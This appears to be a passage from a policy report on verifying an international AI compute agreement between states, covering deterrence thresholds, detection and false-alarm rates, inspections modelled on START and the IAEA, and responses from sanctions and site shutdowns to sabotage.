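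Aarne and Petrie's condition can be turned into a required chance of detection. If an undetected violator is certain to win and a detected one has an even chance, the deterrence formula gives 52%, somewhat more than in Gan's example. The required chance rises to 89% if victory is worth 2 instead of 1.5. With victory still worth 2, it falls to about 51% if the risk of catastrophe is 33% instead of 10%. Aarne and Petrie also note that treating defeat as no better than catastrophe makes agreements look more stable than they are, since most governments would prefer losing to extinction.

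Aarne and Petrie compare two kinds of agreement that both leave chips running. Under the first, chips can do any work but report truthfully what they did. Under the second, chips block forbidden work, and no state can change the rules alone. They think the first is probably more stable, although the second sounds safer. If one state secretly found a way to unlock its chips under the second agreement, its rival might need a long time to unlock its own. Under the first, a state that detects a violation can respond immediately.

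They see two dangers in chips that only report. The first is that if the agreement collapsed, both sides would have large amounts of unrestricted compute, and the race that followed could be extremely fast and dangerous. In their model, this danger partly protects the agreement, since a more dangerous race is less attractive to start. The second, which they consider implausible at present, is that a violation might become decisive within hours, before anyone could respond.

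In a full halt, operators switch their chips off. As with locked chips, a state would need time to reconnect its machines, and its rival could use that time. But a halt is much easier to monitor. In Gan's example, a halt that halved the cost of monitoring but added two months to the restart would last to month 25.4, compared with month 18.9 for an agreement that keeps chips running and lets a state respond immediately.

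The halt would also shut down AI services, making restraint less valuable. If that reduced C from 2.5 to 2.2, the required chance of detection would rise from 32% to 45%, and the same halt would last only to about month 11. The payoffs are invented for illustration, but they suggest that a full halt is more stable only if governments can do without most of their AI services or keep a monitored part of them running.

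A state also has to want to join an agreement. In Aarne and Petrie's model, a leader with an 80% chance of winning the race would accept one if it thought the risk of catastrophe was above 17%. If it thought the risk was lower, the trailing state might have to offer concessions to get it to join.

### What the measured detection rates imply

Some measured detection rates are well above a target of 32%, or even 52%. Kimpson and colleagues' simulated power meter detected 87% of training runs under the strongest disguise within a day, while deterrence in Gan's example requires about a 3% chance of a finding each month. If such a meter worked as well at a real site, a state would have little reason to train secretly on the chips it monitored.

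A state planning a violation would choose the method the verifier was least likely to detect. Suppose the verifier had a 95% chance of detecting a secret run at a declared site, a 90% chance of noticing diverted chips and a 20% chance of finding old chips at a hidden site. The state would use the old chips, because a 20% chance of detection is too low to deter it. Adding more power sensors at declared sites would not deter it either. Avenhaus describes a similar result from arms control, in which inspectors have to concentrate on the violations that would benefit a violator most, because violators concentrate on them too.

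The evidence on hidden sites is too weak to compare with any target, because Clymer's test of satellite images included only four small data centres. Nobody has measured the probability that satellites, electricity records, informants and intelligence agencies would together detect a hidden site, which the formula requires.

Even at declared sites, laboratory detection rates differ from p because they cover one recording or one day, while p covers the whole response window. Repeated checks normally raise the chance of detection, but under Kimpson and colleagues' strongest disguise, more time would not have helped detect an eighth of the runs. After an alarm, the other government also has to become confident enough that a violation occurred to act on it, which uses up part of the response window.

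Deterrence depends on how likely the potential violator thinks detection is. A secret surveillance method may catch a violation, but it cannot deter a government that doesn't know about it. A verifier may therefore have to reveal something about how well its methods work, which could help a violator evade them. Announcing the overall inspection rate, as in Avenhaus and Canty's approach, reveals less than explaining how each detector works.

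No single detection rate suits every state. A system with a 40% chance of detection would deter a state with Gan's payoffs but not one that needs 50%. Avenhaus and Krieger describe a dispute at the International Atomic Energy Agency, where administrators wanted one detection probability for states with different incentives. The American statistician Carl Bennett commented that they were "looking for a technical solution of a political problem". Avenhaus and Krieger add that analysts can often estimate the payoffs only roughly.

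A smaller secret programme is harder to find, but it takes longer to catch up, so the verifier has more time to look. In Gan's paper, the follower secretly resumes its whole normal research programme, which a state could hardly fit into a hidden site. With 1% of those chips, catching up would take about 28 months instead of 12, according to the paper's simpler formula, which ignores growth in compute.

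If each person who knows the secret has a 1% chance per year of reporting it, as in the earlier illustration, about 38 people would provide the 32% chance of detection within 12 months. By month 18, the window for the full programme is 7.1 months, and about 64 people would be needed. Over 28 months, 16 would be enough. A small programme could therefore be easier to deter than a large one if the number of people involved falls more slowly than the number of chips.

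## Responding to an alarm

Detecting a secret training run harms the violator only if a government then acts. Before acting, the government has to rule out a faulty sensor, an innocent cause and a breach too small to matter.

American officials faced the same problem with START, the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991, which limited the United States and the Soviet Union to 6,000 nuclear warheads each under its counting rules. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Verification Technologies* (1990), written for Congress during the negotiations, separated three jobs: collecting information, judging whether it showed a breach, and deciding what to do. Most politicians in both American parties accepted the same minimum test for the treaty: the United States had to be able to detect militarily significant violations in time to correct them. An AI agreement needs a similar test, with the response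 window as the time limit.

### How many alarms would be false

Kimpson's monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work on one GPU. At that rate, 100,000 GPUs would raise about 11,400 alarms an hour if the verifier treated each chip separately. If an analyst needed ten minutes to dismiss each alarm, about 1,900 analysts would have to be on duty at all times. This estimate is based on a single alarm, and the true rate for idle chips could be five times as high.

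Combining the chips' signals would remove most of this burden. Suppose each false alarm lasts a minute and the chips err independently. About 190 of the 100,000 chips would be in alarm at any moment, and that number would rarely change by more than 40. A secret run on 1,000 chips could add as many as 1,000 alarms at once, so the verifier could watch the total instead of individual chips. A software update could cause a similar jump, so operators would have to announce updates in advance.

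Meters on whole sites produce far fewer alarms. Kimpson and colleagues designed their simulated test for a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, so a verifier that starts a new test every day at each of 1,000 sites should expect about one false alarm a day. The simulated results are consistent with a rate from one every two days to more than four a day.

Without the daily restart, each site's chance of ever causing a false alarm would stay below 0.1%, but the test would become slow to detect a change. The running product that measures the evidence typically falls by about 18% with each five-minute recording of permitted work. After a day of permitted work without a restart, a training run whose recordings each multiplied the product by five would take more than three hours to raise an alarm, compared with 25 minutes after a restart.

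One false alarm a day from 1,000 meters is still too many for international inspectors to investigate. In the first eleven months of New START, the United States carried out 16 inspections in Russia, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*. Sending inspectors after every alarm would take about twenty times as many inspections over the same period.

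### How likely an alarm is to be real

The chance that an alarm is real depends on how common violations are, which nobody knows. Suppose one of the 1,000 sites trains secretly on 36 days of the year, or about one site-day in 10,000. The simulated meter caught 87% of runs under the strongest disguise within a day. At that rate it would raise about 32 true alarms in the year and 365 false ones, so any single alarm would have an 8% chance of being real.

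A second source can raise that figure a lot. Suppose, for illustration, that it supports the alarm in half of all real violations and in 5% of innocent cases, and that a third source would perform equally well.

| Site-days with a violation | Chance that the meter's alarm is real | If a second source agrees | If a third source also agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 47% | 90% | 99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8% | 47% | 90% |
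| 1 in 100,000 | 0.9% | 8% | 47% |

The better an agreement deters violations, the larger the share of alarms that will be false. A verifier with a good record of deterrence should therefore require more evidence before accepting an alarm as real, though this will be hard to explain to a worried government.

The table is valid only if no innocent cause affects several sources at once. A second power meter would respond to the same overnight batch of documents as the first, so its agreement would add almost no evidence. Repeating the measurement has the same limitation. If false alarms were independent from day to day, a second alarm at the same site the next day would raise the probability from 8% to 99%, but a site with a regular nightly job may set off the meter every night. Kimpson and colleagues also found that a single A100's power management produced a regular cycle in its power draw.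 The list of harmless cycles they suggest would help, but an operator who knew the list could adjust its training to match an entry.

Better second sources use different evidence, such as a rerun of the logged work, network records or a count of the chips. If the verifier sent inspectors only when a second source agreed, it would inspect about 18 of the 365 false alarms each year, which is close to the number of annual inspections under New START. But it would also act on only 44% of violations instead of 87%. It could catch some of the violations it missed by also investigating a random sample of the alarms that the second source did not support.

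### Asking the operator, then sending inspectors

After checking the sensor, the verifier would ask the operator to explain the alarm. The operator may have made a mistake in its declaration or had a good reason to depart from it. Even a correct alarm from Kimpson's monitor doesn't prove that anyone trained a model, because the monitor also flagged a test run that discarded every update to the weights. The operator should have to support its explanation with logs that match the hashes it handed over earlier.

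The United States and Russia discuss compliance questions in joint commissions. START had a Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission, and the commission for New START met twice in the treaty's first eleven months. An AI agreement would need a much faster channel, since 10,000 H100s can complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in three days.

If the explanation is unsatisfactory, the next step is a short-notice inspection. The IAEA normally has to announce routine inspections at least 24 hours ahead at plants that handle plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and a week ahead elsewhere (IAEA, 2022). It may carry out some of these inspections without notice. Where a state has accepted additional inspection rights, inspectors already at a site can ask to see another part of it with two hours' notice, or less in exceptional circumstances.

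Even a two-hour delay may give an AI operator time to destroy evidence of what its chips were doing. An operator can stop a training run in seconds and delete the weights soon afterwards. Removing 10,000 chips takes much longer and leaves empty racks, cables and cooling equipment behind. Inspectors who arrived the next day could therefore still find undeclared hardware, but they would need sealed meters and earlier hashes to show how the operator had used it. Scher and colleagues would initially give inspectors continuous access to declared chips, so short-notice visits would mainly be for suspected hidden sites.

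States resist visits to suspect sites most. *The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty and Its Verification* (Thomson, 1992) reports that START allowed suspect-site inspections at only three facilities on each side. Either party could request a "special access visit" elsewhere, but the other could take time to prepare, negotiate limits on the visit or refuse it. The Office of Technology Assessment considered a right to inspect "anytime, anywhere" impractical. It estimated that preparing many hundreds of American sites to protect their secrets could cost tens of billions of dollars, compared with perhaps a few hundred million for tens of sites.

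A refusal is also evidence, though often weak. Suppose a guilty state would refuse 80% of the time and an innocent one, protecting military secrets, 20% of the time. A refusal would then raise a 47% suspicion to 78%. If innocent states refused half the time, the suspicion would rise only to 58%. An agreement could make refusals more informative by offering ways to protect secrets. The IAEA uses "managed access", under which a state can restrict what inspectors see as long as they can still settle the question they came to settle.

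### Deciding whether a breach matters

During the 1970s, American officials called a treaty "adequately verifiable" if they could detect militarily significant violations in time to offset them. The Reagan administration wanted to detect smaller violations too, because it thought the United States would suffer politically if the Soviet Union broke treaties at will. It called its standard "effective verification", but the Congressional Research Service found that officials defending a treaty before the Senate used the two standards in much the same way.

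US officials never settled how much cheating on the START treaty would be significant. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Capability of the United States to Monitor Compliance With the Start Treaty* (1992) records that the intelligence agencies could neither confirm nor refute Soviet figures for missiles in storage. They judged only that the Soviet Union had not maintained a large programme to hide several hundred missiles or more. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed forces, considered the risk low but declined to say how many hidden missiles would matter. The committee would have preferred the Chiefs to name the types and levels of cheating that mattered before the agencies worked out how Moscow might cheat.

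Negotiators of an AI agreement could write a scale of responses in advance, based on how much of a lead each breach could produce. If a thousand undeclared H100s turned out to be surplus chips that a company had failed to report, registering them might be enough. A hidden site with 100,000 would call for an immediate response. The scale would not fit every case, because a small breach may be the visible part of a large programme, and a weak model may contain a method that matters more than the model's size.

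START is also a lenient precedent. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence accepted its monitoring gaps largely because the Soviet Union had just collapsed. The committee wrote that the same gaps would cause much more concern if a united and aggressive Soviet Union still existed. The United States and China are active rivals in AI, so each would have reason to demand more certainty than the Senate did in 1992.

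### What nuclear inspectors can teach

The IAEA judges a state on combined evidence rather than on one alarm at one plant. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes how the agency's analysts compare what the state declares, what inspectors find, and what open sources and other governments report. They use all three to reach a conclusion about the whole state roughly once a year.

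This approach suits AI because evidence of a secret project would probably be scattered. A power alarm at one site, a gap in the memory makers' accounts and the disappearance of several dozen researchers from public view might each have an innocent explanation, but together they could justify demanding an inspection. The IAEA also sometimes inspects several plants at once so that a state cannot move the same material between them and have it counted twice, and chip inspections would need the same precaution.

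Some of this could begin without a treaty. Krawec, who examined 24 of the agency's tools, rates a shared database of public information on AI as highly feasible, since independent researchers could build it. Mandatory hardware inventories rank low for feasibility for now because no international body has the power to demand them.

The agency also separates inspectors from the politicians who act on their findings. Its Board of Governors, made up of member states, decides whether a state has broken its obligations and can report that state to the UN Security Council. This separation protects the inspectors' neutrality, but the process can be slow. In February 1993, the agency requested a special inspection of two sites in North Korea. North Korea refused, and the Board reported it to the Security Council about seven weeks later. The Council imposed no sanctions until 2006, the year of North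 Korea's first nuclear test.

A country accused of violating an AI agreement might also help judge the accusation. The United States and China can both veto Security Council resolutions, and they would be the first members of the executive council that Scher and colleagues propose. An international inspectorate could still establish the facts and publish them, but the rival government would decide whether to respond. This is probably why their draft agreement explicitly supports independent monitoring by both countries.

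The comparison with nuclear material also fails in other ways. A finished computation leaves no physical trace unless somebody recorded it, while uranium and plutonium leave particles that inspectors can collect long after the work has stopped. The compute needed for a dangerous model falls as algorithms improve, but the amount of material needed for a bomb is fairly stable. A state can return diverted plutonium, but nobody can be sure of recovering every copy of a model's weights. An AI agreement would also have to subject the two strongest powers to inspections, which the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires only of states without nuclear weapons.

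### Responses short of an attack

Most of the game theory assumes that the injured state would respond by resuming development. It can do so quickly if its chips are still running. Whether a rival would believe this threat depends on how dangerous a renewed race looks. The threat is hardly believable for a small breach, because the injured state would be giving up the whole agreement over a minor loss. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, Russia may have slightly exceeded New START's warhead limit during parts of 2024. The United States stayed in the treaty until it expired in February 2026.

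A smaller response would allow the injured state a training run of the same size as the violator's. That would cancel the violator's gain without ending the agreement, though it would also add to the danger the agreement is meant to prevent. The injured state would have to keep staff and chips ready for such a run. The Office of Technology Assessment suggested similar safeguards for START, such as maintaining factories that could build more weapons if the Soviet Union broke out of the treaty.

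Cutting off chip supplies works slowly. A violator could keep using the chips it already has, so it would finish a month-long training run before it felt the shortage. But if its stock would otherwise have doubled every six months, as in Gan's example, a year without new chips would leave it with a quarter of the compute it expected. The threat is credible against most countries because so few companies make advanced chips. It is weaker against China, since the United States already restricts exports there and China makes some chips itself. The threat would be stronger if the United States had first relaxed those controls as part of the agreement. China could not cut off American chip supplies in return, although it could restrict exports of rare earths.

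Sanctions on trade, finance or travel have a similar weakness. Governments can announce them within days, but they usually take months or years to hurt the target, and they also hurt the country imposing them. They seem most useful for making smaller states join and comply, which is the main role Scher and colleagues give them. The United States and China could back such sanctions together. If either were the violator, the other would be sanctioning one of its largest trading partners, and allies might not follow. Even slow sanctions can help deter a state that expects them to last long after a violation.

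Shutting down the site is the fastest peaceful response, because a government can have the power cut within minutes. The threat of a shutdown is credible when a company has broken the rules against its government's wishes. The threat is weak when the government ordered the violation, because foreign inspectors cannot make it disconnect its own data centre.

The parties could make a shutdown easier to accept by agreeing to it before anyone is under suspicion. A confirmed sensor reading would automatically suspend work at the site until the check was complete. With one false alarm a day across 1,000 sites and two days for each check, about two sites would be off at any time, or 0.2% of capacity if the sites were of equal size. A fund could compensate innocent operators. The suspension would also stop a prohibited run from progressing while officials argued about it, and the other parties would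 know within hours if a government refused to carry it out.

### Sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states can deter one another by threatening to disable AI projects. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that made an aggressive bid for dominance in AI would face covert cyberattacks and, as a last resort, strikes on its data centres. They believe this threat already exists, because large AI projects are hard to hide and easy to damage. To limit escalation, they recommend that states make clear in advance which steps they would take and in what order, and build data centres far from cities.

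Sabotage has an advantage over the other responses because it doesn't need the violator's consent. Scher and colleagues also keep it in reserve, listing the disruption of a dangerous project among their means of enforcement. But sabotage requires a known target, and violations at sites nobody has found are the hardest to deter.

Missiles can reach a known building within hours of an order, but a cyberattack usually needs access that the attacker has prepared long before. The other side may discover that preparation and treat it as hostile even if nobody has broken the agreement. Neither method is sure to end a project. Operators can keep copies of the weights elsewhere and continue on other chips, so an attack may delay the project by only weeks or months.

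Misjudgement is a greater danger here than with any other response. In the table's middle row, a site has a 47% chance of being in violation when two sources agree, so if governments attacked whenever that happened, more than half of their attacks would hit sites that had complied. Covert sabotage is also easy to misread because large training runs often stop due to ordinary faults. A victim might mistake an attack for a fault and learn nothing from it, or mistake a fault for an attack and retaliate.

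The risk of escalation makes the threat of a strike hard to believe between nuclear powers. An American strike on a data centre in China, or a Chinese strike on one in Texas, would be an act of war. A government would hardly risk war over a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP. It might if it believed its rival was about to gain the power to disarm it, the situation Katzke and Futerman warn about in their argument against racing. The threat is therefore most credible when leaders are most frightened and have the least time to check whether the alarm is true.

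Relying on sabotage could also damage verification. An inventory with the address of every large data centre could also serve as a target list, and inspectors who learn how a site is powered and cooled would also know how to disable it. A government that expected attacks would have a reason to disperse its chips, put them underground and leave some undeclared.
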